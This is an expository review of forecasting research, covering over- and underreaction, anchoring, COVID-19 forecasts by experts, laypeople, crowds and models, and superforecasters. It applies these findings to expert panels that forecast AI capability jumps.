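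AI forecasts may not divide so neatly. The model in Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and signals are noisy, as is the case with AI measurements. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* adds that the usual pattern can fail when people neglect several features of the situation at once. A panelist looking at a new time horizon could neglect the noise, the test's history and the chance that the trend has changed.

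### Small steps in forecasting tournaments

News about a war or an election arrives over months, not all at once as it does on a card. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied the geopolitical tournament that produced most of LEAP's superforecasters. Their main sample was 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. Half of the questions stayed open for 81 days or less, and forecasters could change their answers at any time.

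The researchers measured how each person revised their forecasts on half of the questions and how accurate they were on the other half. People who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.292, against 0.432 for people who made large, infrequent ones. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, double the scale used earlier.) The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed them by 11.

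People who revised their forecasts in small steps were already more accurate on their first forecast, and their lead had narrowed by the last, so small steps were mostly a sign of a good starting point. People who updated often started no more accurate than anyone else but finished well ahead. Those who re-entered the same number tended to be less accurate.

Smaller revisions would not necessarily improve forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved scores by 0.3%, and 65% of forecasters would have gained from moving further. This suggests slight underreaction. Yet by the movement test from the previous section, forecasters moved too much on average, especially those who took large steps. Both results could hold if revisions contained a lot of random error,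 which adds movement even when the response to real news is too small.

It is much less certain that small revisions help when the world changes abruptly. Of the questions that had a status quo, 77% ended with it intact, which favours people who revise their forecasts only slightly. Atanasov and colleagues separated the questions where timing mattered and nothing changed from all the others. In the first group, an increase of one standard deviation in revision size went with a standardised score 0.087 worse. In the second, the difference was 0.028 with a standard error of 0.022, so it could easily be zero. The advantage of frequent updating was similar in the two groups, at 0.053 and 0.045.

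Atanasov and colleagues argue that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. That seems fair for how often forecasters update, but their own comparison gives little support for the claim about the size of each update. The comparison is inconclusive because only 165 forecasters answered enough questions in the group that ended in change, and that group also included elections with no status quo. They accept that the findings may not apply to fields such as clinical trials, where most of the information comes from a few announcements.

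A proper test would compare forecasts made just before and just after a shock. If the evidence justifies 67% but a cautious forecaster moves only from 20% to 30%, the caution adds (0.67 − 0.30)², or 0.14, to the expected penalty on the ordinary Brier scale for as long as the 30% stands. A forecaster who revises again a week later incurs a much smaller penalty overall than a panelist who has to wait for the next survey wave.

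### When the average lags behind its members

Panels usually publish an average or a median, which can move differently from individual members' forecasts. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) compared each revision of the average inflation forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1969 and 2010 with the error that remained. When the average rose by 1 percentage point, inflation typically came in another 1.23 points above the new forecast, so the average had moved only about 45% of the way to actual inflation (1/2.23). The standard error on the 1.23 was 0.50, so the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, but the 2015 journal article also found that average forecasts lagged across US and international data.

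Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the same method to individual forecasters and found that they typically overreacted to news, while the average forecast underreacted.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose next year's time horizon will be either 3 hours longer or 3 hours shorter than everyone now expects, with equal odds. Each member of a large panel hears a separate rumour about which, and each rumour has a two-in-three chance of being right. Someone who hears "longer" should raise their forecast by 1 hour, because 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3 = 1. Suppose everyone overreacts and moves their forecast by 2 hours instead.

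If the truth is "longer", two thirds of the panel add 2 hours and one third subtract 2, so the average rises by only 0.67 hours when the true change is 3. The average moves far too little even though each member moves twice as far as their own rumour justified. If everyone had reacted correctly, it would have risen by only 0.33 hours. The rumours together are enough to identify the answer almost perfectly, but each member has heard only one.

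This explanation only works if people have different information. If the whole panel hears the same rumour, everyone's forecast moves by 2 hours in the same direction, and the average moves too far as well. A published METR result is closer to a shared rumour, while knowledge of unreleased models inside AI companies is closer to information that differs from person to person.

Economists disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact or underreact to new information. Fuhrer (2018) studied individual answers from the same US survey, a European one and a survey of American consumers, and found that people significantly underreacted. The evidence that the average forecast lags is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual forecasters overreact. Some of the lag may come from forecasters who dislike changing their story in front of clients, although Coibion and Gorodnichenko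 found similar results for consumers, who have no clients.

The lag was much smaller after shocks that everybody noticed. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little of it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when forecasters made large revisions, and it also shrank a few quarters into recessions. This fits poorly with the card experiments, in which people underreacted to the strongest signals. One possible reason is that people often don't read ordinary economic news, whereas participants in an experiment have to look at the card. Forecasters may therefore respond faster to a capability jump that makes the front pages than to one that appears only as a new point on METR's chart.

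### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a number people saw earlier shifts their later judgments toward it by more than the evidence it provides would justify. In the best-known demonstration, described in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

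The anchoring effect replicates well. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples four anchoring questions and found large effects on all four. The questions gave people true bounds, such as that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet. Some participants may have reasonably taken the number as a hint, whereas the number from the 1974 wheel could not have been one.

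Expertise offers limited protection against anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and business students inspect a house and gave them information packs with different asking prices. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference in asking price, and the students' by 48%. Some of this movement may have been sensible, because an asking price carries some information. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested an uninformative number by having German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 chose sentences averaging about 8 months, compared with about 5 months for those who rolled a 3.

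A panelist's previous forecast is a more reasonable anchor than a dice roll because it reflects what the panelist knew at the time. Staying close to it is correct when little has happened since, so an unchanged forecast isn't evidence of anchoring by itself. To detect anchoring, researchers need to randomize whether panelists see their previous forecasts.

### Predictions for AI panels

These findings lead to six predictions about what panels will do after a capability jump. Most of them need several jumps to test.

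1. **Near-term forecasts move too little.** After a clear public result, forecasts for a fixed date a few months away should keep moving in the same direction in the next wave, even without further news. If they hold steady, the quick adjustment after September 2001 is the better guide.

2. **Long-range forecasts move too much.** The probability that members give to some capability arriving by 2050 should jump after a headline result and fall back in a later, quieter wave.

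3. **Noise makes too little difference.** Organisers could describe a hypothetical result to the whole panel, giving half of the members a wide margin of error and the rest a narrow one. System neglect predicts that the two halves will revise by similar amounts.

4. **Small steps lose their advantage.** Members who usually make small revisions should score best in quiet periods. In the first wave after a jump their lead should shrink or reverse, while frequent updaters keep theirs.

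5. **The average lags most when news is private.** It should fall furthest behind when the important facts are scattered among company insiders. After a result that everyone has seen, the average should err in the same direction as its typical member.

6. **Old answers hold new ones back.** Members who see their previous forecast should revise less than members who don't, and experts should show nearly as large an effect as the public.

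## COVID-19 surveys of experts and the public

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the UK public, almost all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020.

Participants estimated how many people in the UK would die from COVID-19 by 31 December and how many would catch it. They also estimated how many of every 1,000 infected people would die, in the UK and worldwide. After each estimate, they gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Members of the public also took a numeracy test. Some of them had found the instructions hard to follow, so Recchia and colleagues analysed the top-scoring quarter separately.

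The table gives each group's median estimate, followed by the share of its members whose 75% range contained the outcome.

| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |
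| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |

Every group expected far too few deaths. The public also expected far too few infections, but greatly overestimated the share of infected people who would die. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain about three of the four outcomes, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average and the public's contained 0.5.

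Only the death toll was counted directly, as the number of people who died within 28 days of a positive test. Recchia and colleagues calculated infections by dividing the 75,346 deaths by an infection fatality rate of 1.18%, which a team at Imperial College London had estimated in October 2020. The result is about 6.4 million infections. The table uses the same Imperial figure for the UK fatality rate. A true rate of 0.9% would mean 8.4 million infections, and a rate of 1.5% would mean 5 million. The experts' median is too low in either case and the public's is much further off, so the ranking of the groups doesn't depend on the exact rate.

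The world figure is less certain. Recchia and colleagues applied Imperial's rates for each age group to the age distribution of the world's population. This assumes that the virus infected all ages equally and that a 70-year-old ran the same risk in every country.

### How much the UK survey can show

The experts' lead varied widely by question. Recchia and colleagues built a linear pool for each group and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole distribution lies from the outcome. The experts' pool scored 22% lower than the numerate laypeople's on deaths and 10% lower on infections, but 72% lower on the world fatality rate and 83% lower on the UK rate.

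By April 2020 scientists already had preliminary estimates of the fatality rate, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on those two questions because they knew these estimates. Such knowledge is a good reason to ask an expert, but it isn't evidence that experts can predict the course of an epidemic. The question about deaths required the most forecasting, and the experts' median answer was only 5,000 above the numerate laypeople's and 45,000 below the actual number.

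Recchia and colleagues also defined "expert" broadly. They recruited through social media and accepted epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists and clinicians, the people whom journalists were asking for predictions. Their sample included 65 statisticians and 44 modellers, but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people counted in more than one role. The results are therefore weak evidence about epidemiologists, and weaker evidence about the scientists who advised the government.

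Recchia and colleagues argue that a stricter choice of experts would, if anything, have widened the gap with the public. That is plausible for the estimates but less clear for the ranges. Recchia and colleagues also cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts who advised policymakers and spoke to the media more often were more overconfident about geopolitics. A panel of the most prominent epidemiologists might therefore have given more accurate medians but even narrower ranges.

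The number of deaths also depended on what the government did over the following eight months, and the question didn't specify which restrictions to assume. Someone who forecast 30,000 deaths may have misjudged the virus, or may have understood it well and expected tighter restrictions, and we can't tell which from the survey. The missing assumption is a better excuse for a wrong median than for a narrow range, since a forecaster who is unsure what the government will do should give a wider range.

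The experts' ranges were too narrow for what happened in 2020, but this doesn't by itself show that the experts were overconfident. They were all forecasting the same pandemic, so most of the ranges could miss together even if each was reasonable. The four outcomes also overlap, because the infection figure is the death toll divided by the fatality rate. The 372 ranges from the 93 experts who answered everything therefore amount to only a few independent tests. Anchoring may also have narrowed the ranges, since everyone had to give a single number first.

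Other evidence strengthens the case that experts are overconfident. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Lin and Bier of 27 studies, mostly of professionals making judgments in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90% of the true values fell within the participants' 90% ranges. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, only 37% of which came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Experts' Ebola forecasts tended to be too high, so forecasters of epidemics don't always err towards optimism. Pooling experts' forecasts can widen the range. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, US experts also expected too few deaths, but their pooled 90% intervals contained the outcome in all five surveys.

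### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

In mid-March 2020, Glöckner and colleagues asked members of the German public how many people in Germany would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. According to Recchia and colleagues, the actual toll passed the median answer 16 days later, at the start of April.

*East Asia's success against COVID-19* (Rieger, 2020) reports a second German survey, which tracked the same question through the year. Rieger recruited respondents through German universities, and 71% were students. At the end of March their median forecast was 3,000 deaths. By mid-April 3,569 people had died, according to *An anchor in troubled times*, a study of trust in science in Germany. The median forecast rose to 15,000 in April and 20,000 in May, then fell to 10,000 in June, when new cases were less frequent, and was barely higher in October. The toll was 10,661 by 1 November, so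 the typical October respondent expected hardly any more deaths, just as a second wave was building. Rieger puts the final figure at 34,194.

Different people answered each time, and the June survey had only 49 respondents, so the fall from 20,000 to 10,000 may partly reflect who replied. But the October survey had 812 respondents, and its median was just as low. People seem to have forecast the rest of the year from the most recent weeks. Their answers also converged over time on a number that was far too low, so their growing agreement was a misleading sign of how much they knew.

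Neither German survey included experts, so they can't show whether experts would have done better. People who write forecasting questions for a living also had trouble anticipating the toll. Good Judgment Open's *How many deaths attributed to COVID-19 will have been reported* (2020) asked about UK deaths by 1 June, and its highest option was "more than 7,000". The site closed the question on 9 April because the toll had already passed that number. Recchia and colleagues were running their survey that same week, so a typical member of the UK public expected the toll to less than triple in the remaining eight and a half months.

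A common explanation is that people can't picture exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) describes people as grossly underestimating such growth and being overconfident in their estimates. In online surveys by Lammers, Crusius and Gast in March 2020, most people vastly underestimated how fast the virus was spreading.

This probably explains much of the error in March, but it can't by itself explain forecasts for December. If UK deaths had doubled every week from 7,000 on 9 April, they would have exceeded the country's population by mid-July. A good forecaster had to understand the doubling and judge when it would stop and whether it would resume in the autumn.

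The public underestimated some risks of COVID-19 and overestimated others. In *On the gap between objective and perceived risks of COVID-19*, Kowall, Jöckel and colleagues (2023) report a survey of 5,783 people in Germany in spring 2020. On average, respondents saw a 26% chance that the virus would make them dangerously ill within a year. The researchers' rough estimate of the actual risk for adults was about 0.4%. The UK public expected too little spread and too many deaths among those infected. A policymaker would have thought people complacent from their death forecasts alone, but terrified from their estimates of personal risk alone.

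### Social scientists and social change

Experts had little or no advantage when the questions were about society. *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 717 behavioural scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, in April and early May 2020. The scientists predicted how depression, loneliness, trust, violent crime and other aspects of US life would change. For the ten aspects with good national data from six months later, they got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

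A sample of 394 Americans was about as accurate as the scientists. The data were 95 times as likely if the two groups were equally accurate as if they differed. Scientists who reported expertise in a topic were no more accurate on it than the other scientists. The scientists were less confident than the public.

The scientists largely agreed with one another, so their average of 50.5% doesn't mean they were guessing. But their agreement didn't indicate whether they were correct, since 89% were right about depression and only 13% about life satisfaction. Some of the errors may have arisen because Hutcherson and colleagues measured change from April or May 2020, when the pandemic had already begun to affect people. A psychologist who rightly thought the pandemic would make people less satisfied would still be scored as wrong if satisfaction had already fallen by April and then partly recovered.

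Hutcherson and colleagues tested whether the scientists' warnings had led governments to prevent the predicted harms. In the autumn, they asked 270 scientists how things had changed over the previous six months. If policy had averted the harms, these answers should have been milder and more accurate than the forecasts. Overall accuracy rose only to 51.9%, and the answers on depression and well-being, where policy could have helped most, were generally more extreme and less accurate. Since the scientists misjudged even what had already happened, unforeseeable events can't fully explain the errors in the forecasts.

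*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a larger project that collected numerical forecasts as well as predictions of direction. The psychologist Igor Grossmann, who also worked on the Hutcherson study, led its two tournaments. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists forecast monthly values for up to 12 US measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, for the following year. The organisers gave the teams and 802 members of the public the same 39 months of past data.

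The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four of the 12 measures, and the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. The organisers also compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple methods: taking the historical average, extending a straight line, and using a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn from the past. The scientists beat all three methods on one measure, and on five in a second tournament that November.

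Beating all three simple models is a demanding standard, because nobody could have known beforehand which would do best on which measure. The scientists tended to do worse than the average of the three in the first tournament and somewhat better in the second. Simple models often matched or beat the experts, especially at the start of the shock, but someone in May 2020 would still have had to choose the right model.

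The teams' forecasts for many measures started close to the last few values they had seen, from January to March 2020. Their errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six, which is unusual because the near future is normally easier to predict. Several measures had moved sharply when the pandemic began and then drifted back towards their old levels. The forecasts had stayed near those levels, so the errors shrank partly because the measures moved back.

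Teams forecast more accurately with newer data. For November 2020 to April 2021, teams that entered both tournaments had an average error of 2.54 with their May forecasts and 1.99 with their autumn ones. An error of 1 equals the average error, in the earlier data, of assuming that each month would repeat the last. But teams that updated an old forecast did no better than the 34 teams that joined in November. This suggests that asking an AI panel again is worthwhile mainly because its members have new evidence, whether or not they have forecast the same thing before.

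### Why expertise helped in one case and not the other

Numeracy explains some of the difference between experts and the public, but it seems mostly to have made people's answers consistent with one another. In the UK survey, the numerate laypeople's medians of 25,000 deaths and 800,000 infections imply 31 deaths per 1,000 infections, almost exactly the 30 they gave when asked directly. Their answers were still far from the truth. The medians for the whole public imply 80 deaths per 1,000 infections, twice the 40 they gave. This check is rough because medians of different questions needn't match exactly.

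The experts' medians were consistent and much closer to the outcome on infections and fatality rates, which suggests that they knew something the numerate laypeople didn't, possibly that tests were missing most infections. A layperson who took "infected" to mean "confirmed by a test" would have underestimated infections and overestimated the fatality rate, and the public made both errors.

Social scientists had no equivalent of a published fatality rate. Hutcherson and colleagues point out that psychology had no formal model of how a whole society changes in a once-in-a-century event, and that psychologists learn more about explaining the behaviour of individuals and small groups than about predicting national trends. About half of the teams in the tournaments relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's.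 The Forecasting Collaborative found that teams that used the historical data did beat the public. Forecasters who had published research on a topic did only very slightly better than those who hadn't. Complicated statistical models did worse than simple ones.

The experts' advantage also depended on the kind of outcome, and was greatest on the fatality rates and much smaller on the death toll. Social scientists had little advantage on most of the social measures. A fatality rate depends mainly on the virus, the ages of those infected and their treatment, so an early estimate can stay roughly right for months. A death toll also depends on how governments and the public respond. Measures such as political polarization depend on almost everything that happens in a country, including an election and the protests after George Floyd's murder.

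Questions about AI vary in the same way. The time horizon of a company's unreleased model is like the fatality rate, because some people have already seen a good estimate and asking them should help. The longest published horizon at the end of the year is more like the death toll, because it also depends on what companies decide to build and release. The median forecasts of that horizon from LEAP's experts and the public were proportionally even closer than the median forecasts of deaths from the UK experts and numerate laypeople.

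## COVID-19 panels, forecasting platforms and superforecasters

Recchia and colleagues questioned each person once, but in the United States the biostatisticians Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed the same group of experts every week from February to May 2020. They started before any large forecasting model of the US outbreak was public. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports the results of their 13 surveys. All 41 participants built or interpreted models of infectious disease professionally, and between 15 and 22 of them answered each week. McAndrew and Reich combined the answers in an equally weighted linear pool and sent a summary to state and federal health agencies.

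The outbreak also soon made the questions outdated. One question in the first survey, reproduced in McAndrew's slides *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*, was whether the US would have more than 100 confirmed cases by 1 April, and it had more than 120,000.

### Forecasts of cases and deaths

In every survey, respondents predicted the total number of confirmed US cases at the end of that week. Over the first four surveys, the pool's median was on average 51% below the outcome. Over the other nine, the average difference was 2.5%.

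That improvement is less impressive than it looks. In averages like these, forecasts that are too high cancel out forecasts that are too low. A running total also gets easier to predict as it grows, because most of the cases in next Sunday's total have already been confirmed. On 20 April the US already had 751,062 confirmed cases. If the week then brought 200,000 more, a forecaster who expected 160,000 would be 20% too low on new cases but only about 4% too low on the total. The experts started getting weekly feedback on 9 March, which may have helped. But the epidemic's growth also slowed, and the question format changed on 13 April, so it's hard to say how much they learned.

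The pool's 90% intervals contained the outcome in all 13 surveys. If the weeks were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this about one time in four (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25), so the record is consistent with good calibration. It is also consistent with intervals that were too wide, as McAndrew and Reich thought they might be.

Five of the surveys, between 16 March and 4 May, asked how many people in the US would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The reported toll was 336,802. The pool's medians ranged from 150,000 to more than 250,000, all well below that. All five intervals (four at 90% and the last at 80%) contained the toll, but they were very wide. The 16 March interval started at 6,000 deaths, fewer than in a mild flu season, and the 30 March interval went up to 1.7 million.

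That range was too wide for hospitals to plan around, but the pool's probabilities were more useful. In mid-March, when the US had fewer than 100 deaths, the pool gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The experts' median was too low, and an official who read only that number would not have known that they considered more than 250,000 deaths almost as likely as not.

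The question's wording may have lowered the experts' estimates. McAndrew shows that an early version began by telling them that seasonal flu had killed between 11,000 and 95,000 Americans a year over the previous nine seasons. The median estimates were far above that range, so any anchoring was limited, but measuring it would have required a second group that hadn't seen the flu figures.

The UK survey hadn't told participants what restrictions to assume. In three of their last surveys, McAndrew and Reich avoided this problem by asking for two forecasts of a state's daily cases a few weeks later, one if it relaxed its restrictions and one if it didn't. For Texas, the pool's median forecasts were 1,358 and 825 cases. Texas reopened its shops, and the forecast for that scenario was 23% off, compared with 54% for the other. In Georgia and Washington, the forecasts for the scenario the researchers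 judged closer to events were 18% and 5% off, and the other forecasts were 75% and 76% off.

These results depend on deciding afterwards which scenario a state had followed. McAndrew and Reich counted Georgia as not having loosened restrictions because it extended stay-at-home orders for people at high risk, but Georgia had already begun to reopen. If Georgia is instead counted as having loosened them, the experts' error for that state was 75%.

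### A forecast six times too low

In March 2020 the news site FiveThirtyEight published a survey of experts that later drew a lot of criticism. On average, 18 experts expected about 20,000 confirmed US cases by late that month. The actual count was 122,653, about six times as many, and only 3 of the 18 had given an 80% range that contained it.

These were almost certainly members of the same panel. The project's web page, McAndrew and Reich's *COVID19 expert survey*, lists FiveThirtyEight's coverage beside the survey of 16–17 March. An anonymous forum post, *expert opinions*, copies what appears to be that survey's summary and also gives the number of experts as 18. An earlier version of the study, *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 outbreak* (McAndrew and Reich, 2020), mentions questions about cases one and two weeks ahead, which would fit a forecast for the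 end of March. Some readers suspected that FiveThirtyEight had printed the wrong date, but one of its journalists appears to have confirmed the chart.

According to the forum post, the experts expected cases to triple in the first week. Its other figures imply that the US had about 3,500 confirmed cases on 15 March, so tripling would have given about 10,500 on 22 March. Their forecast of 20,000 for the end of the month therefore implies that they expected the count to less than double in the second week. The count grew about 35-fold in two weeks, or nearly sixfold per week. Some of that growth probably came from wider testing, which found infections that already existed. The experts had to forecast changes in testing as well as the spread of the virus, much as AI forecasters have to allow for changes in METR's tests.

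So in the same week, the panel produced both a well-known failure and one of its 13 successful intervals. The successful interval was for the panel's pooled forecast only one week ahead, whereas the figure of 3 out of 18 refers to individuals.

### What pooling repairs

When members of a panel disagree, a linear pool of their forecasts is wider than those forecasts are on average, because its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose half of a panel expects 10,000 cases and the other half expects 20,000, each with a standard deviation of 1,000. The pool has a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of √(1,000² + 5,000²), or about 5,100, which is about five times each member's. An outcome of 20,000 would be ten standard deviations above the mean for half of the members but only about one above the pool's mean. An outcome of 122,653 would be far outside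 the pool's forecast as well as every member's.

The real March panel was less uniform than that, and the published figures don't show whether its pooled forecast missed. Suppose that each expert's 80% range left 10% of the probability on either side and that the 15 experts who missed were all too low. Those 15 then gave at most a 10% chance to a count of 122,653 or more, and the other three gave it between 10% and 90%. The pooled probability was therefore between 2% and 23%. The pool's 80% interval would have contained the outcome if that probability was at least 10%.

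The scoring rule penalized narrow ranges especially heavily. McAndrew and Reich used the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to what actually happened. In the early surveys, they asked each expert for the smallest, most likely and largest possible number of cases and built a triangular distribution from the answers. If the actual number exceeded an expert's largest, that expert had assigned it zero probability and received the worst possible score. The pooled forecast could receive that score only if every expert had assigned the outcome zero probability.

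In each of the first five surveys, the median expert's forecast of cases a week ahead scored worse than a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster" that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any expert had given. The median expert beat this benchmark in seven of the last eight surveys.

The pool was in the top half of the forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. On average it ranked at the 73rd percentile, higher than any expert who had completed at least ten surveys, although it was seldom the best forecast. Relying on the best experts instead would have been difficult, because those who did well one week were hardly more likely to do well the next. McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to people with better records, but this didn't improve the pool significantly. Thirteen weeks may have been too short to identify the best forecasters, and a new AI panel would also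 have difficulty identifying them.

Pooling can't correct an error that everyone shares. McAndrew and Reich also asked the experts what share of US infections testing had detected, and the pool's medians were between 6% and 16%. Computer models from the same weeks gave similar estimates. But models fitted a year later mostly put the number of infections in early March 100 to 1,000 times higher than the experts or the models had at the time. These later estimates are very uncertain, and the gap had narrowed by the end of April. The experts may have taken their numbers from the early models, in which case the similar estimates were not independent confirmation.

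### Crowds against computer models

By the autumn of 2020, epidemiologists had better data and many working models, so researchers could test whether human judgment still added anything. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts of weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 21 weeks from October 2020 to March 2021. Thirty-two people took part, 17 of them self-described experts in forecasting or epidemiology, but most entered only one round. The combined human forecast typically drew on six people's predictions, and the only two people who took part every week were co-authors of the study.

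Bosse and colleagues compared the crowd with two simple models of their own and with an ensemble of, on average, five models from other research teams. In their "renewal" model, infections kept spreading at the latest estimated rate. Their "convolution" model estimated deaths from earlier cases. They scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which adds up the widths of a forecast's ranges and penalises outcomes that fall outside them. For a 90% range, missing by one case adds as much to the score as widening the range by 20 cases. The table shows scores for forecasts two weeks ahead relative to the ensemble, and lower is better.

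| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The crowd beat the ensemble on cases and lost to it on deaths at every horizon. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are relatively good at foreseeing trends that depend on many things outside the model, but poor at judging exactly how this week's cases turn into deaths a few weeks later, which a model can calculate. No method predicted that German cases would peak in November, but the human forecasters adapted fastest, possibly because they knew about the partial lockdown and stricter testing rules.

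The crowd's ranges were far too narrow. Its 90% intervals for cases contained 55% of the outcomes two weeks ahead and only 38% four weeks ahead. One reason may be that Bosse and colleagues combined the answers by averaging percentiles, whereas McAndrew and Reich averaged probabilities. If one person's 90% range is 8,000 to 12,000 and another's is 18,000 to 22,000, averaging their percentiles gives 13,000 to 17,000, which is as wide as each of their ranges and overlaps neither. Averaging their probabilities, known as a linear pool, gives about 8,400 to 21,600 if both distributions are bell-shaped. Averaging percentiles can improve the central estimate, but the combined range is only as wide as the members' ranges are on average. The two projects also asked different people and used different horizons, so the averaging method may not explain the whole difference.

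Human judgment may help less when a disease is new to a region. Bosse and colleagues cite a study by Farrow and colleagues in which people predicted two US flu seasons better than computer models did, but did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 chikungunya outbreak in the Americas, where the disease had been almost unknown. A jump in AI capabilities may be more like the chikungunya outbreak.

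McAndrew and other researchers later combined human forecasts with those from 46 computer models. Each month from January to June 2021, they collected forecasts of new US cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. The human forecasts came from 68 members of Metaculus, a site where people build up public forecasting records, and, from February, 323 members of Good Judgment Open, a similar site. Adding the human forecasts improved the forecasts of cases under several of the methods they tried, and made little difference for deaths. That matches the German and Polish result, but the project covered only six forecasts of each kind, at a time when cases and deaths were falling.

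Individual people tended to score slightly worse than the models, but as a group they did about as well. In all six surveys, however, the median human and median model forecasts of cases were either both too high or both too low, so averaging the two could not cancel the error. People also submitted fewer forecasts. By the models' deadline, the average person had no forecast for 71% of the targets, compared with 34% for the average model.

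### Experts against skilled generalists

After the panel's bad forecast in March, some people asked whether Metaculus had done better. Its members had answered a slightly different question, about cases in the whole of the Americas by 27 March, and one forum user found that their median at about the same time was also too low by a factor of around six. Forecasting enthusiasts later compared Metaculus with the experts on matching questions. The experts were slightly ahead at first, and Metaculus was ahead once more questions had resolved. These comparisons were informal and covered only a few questions, and the difference is probably small, since the lead changed as more questions resolved.

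They raised a good objection to the defence that epidemiologists study disease and don't claim to predict what governments will do. A new policy can hardly affect the case count within a week, because people take days to develop symptoms, get tested and receive a result. A forecast six days ahead depends mostly on how many people are already infected and how testing will change. So if generalists did better on those questions, it can't have been only because they were better at predicting government decisions.

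The largest experiment on this subject mostly took place before the pandemic. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest the team ran with the forecasting company Hypermind from January 2019 to March 2020. The 562 volunteers forecast 61 questions about 19 diseases, including Ebola, influenza and, at the end, COVID-19. Just over half of them were public-health professionals. Another 132 or so had successfully forecast politics and business for Hypermind, and few of these worked in health.

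The average participant did no better than someone giving every remaining answer the same probability, with average Brier scores of 0.466 and 0.465 respectively on the 54 questions that allowed a fair comparison. Averaging everyone's forecasts improved the score to 0.331, which only six individuals beat. Using only the most recent 30% of forecasts improved it to 0.276. A full algorithm, which also gave more weight to accurate and active forecasters and made the final probabilities more extreme, scored 0.245, better than any individual.

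Discarding old answers therefore improved the average more than all the later refinements combined. This matters for AI panels, which often keep a forecast in the published median until the survey closes. However, participants could see a version of the crowd's forecast after entering their first one, so some of the gain may have come from later answers including information from earlier ones.

Of the ten best forecasters, seven worked in public health or another health field, almost exactly the share among all participants (69%). Five were Hypermind's skilled forecasters, who made up 23% of participants. If background made no difference, five or more of them would reach the top ten about 6% of the time. This is a slight sign that a forecasting record mattered more than a career in health. But people earned points for each day on which they beat the median, so practised forecasters may have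 done better just by entering more questions. The winner was one of the few public-health professionals who were also skilled Hypermind forecasters.

### How strong is the case for superforecasters?

The research consultancy Arb looked for every study that compared experts with skilled forecasters in any field. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports 99% confidence that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confidence that they beat simple models. Arb found surprisingly few studies of whether they beat experts, and many of those were poor. In some, the experts had goals other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to form a good average. The only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of the work by Sell and colleagues, found that the forecasters were about 3% better.

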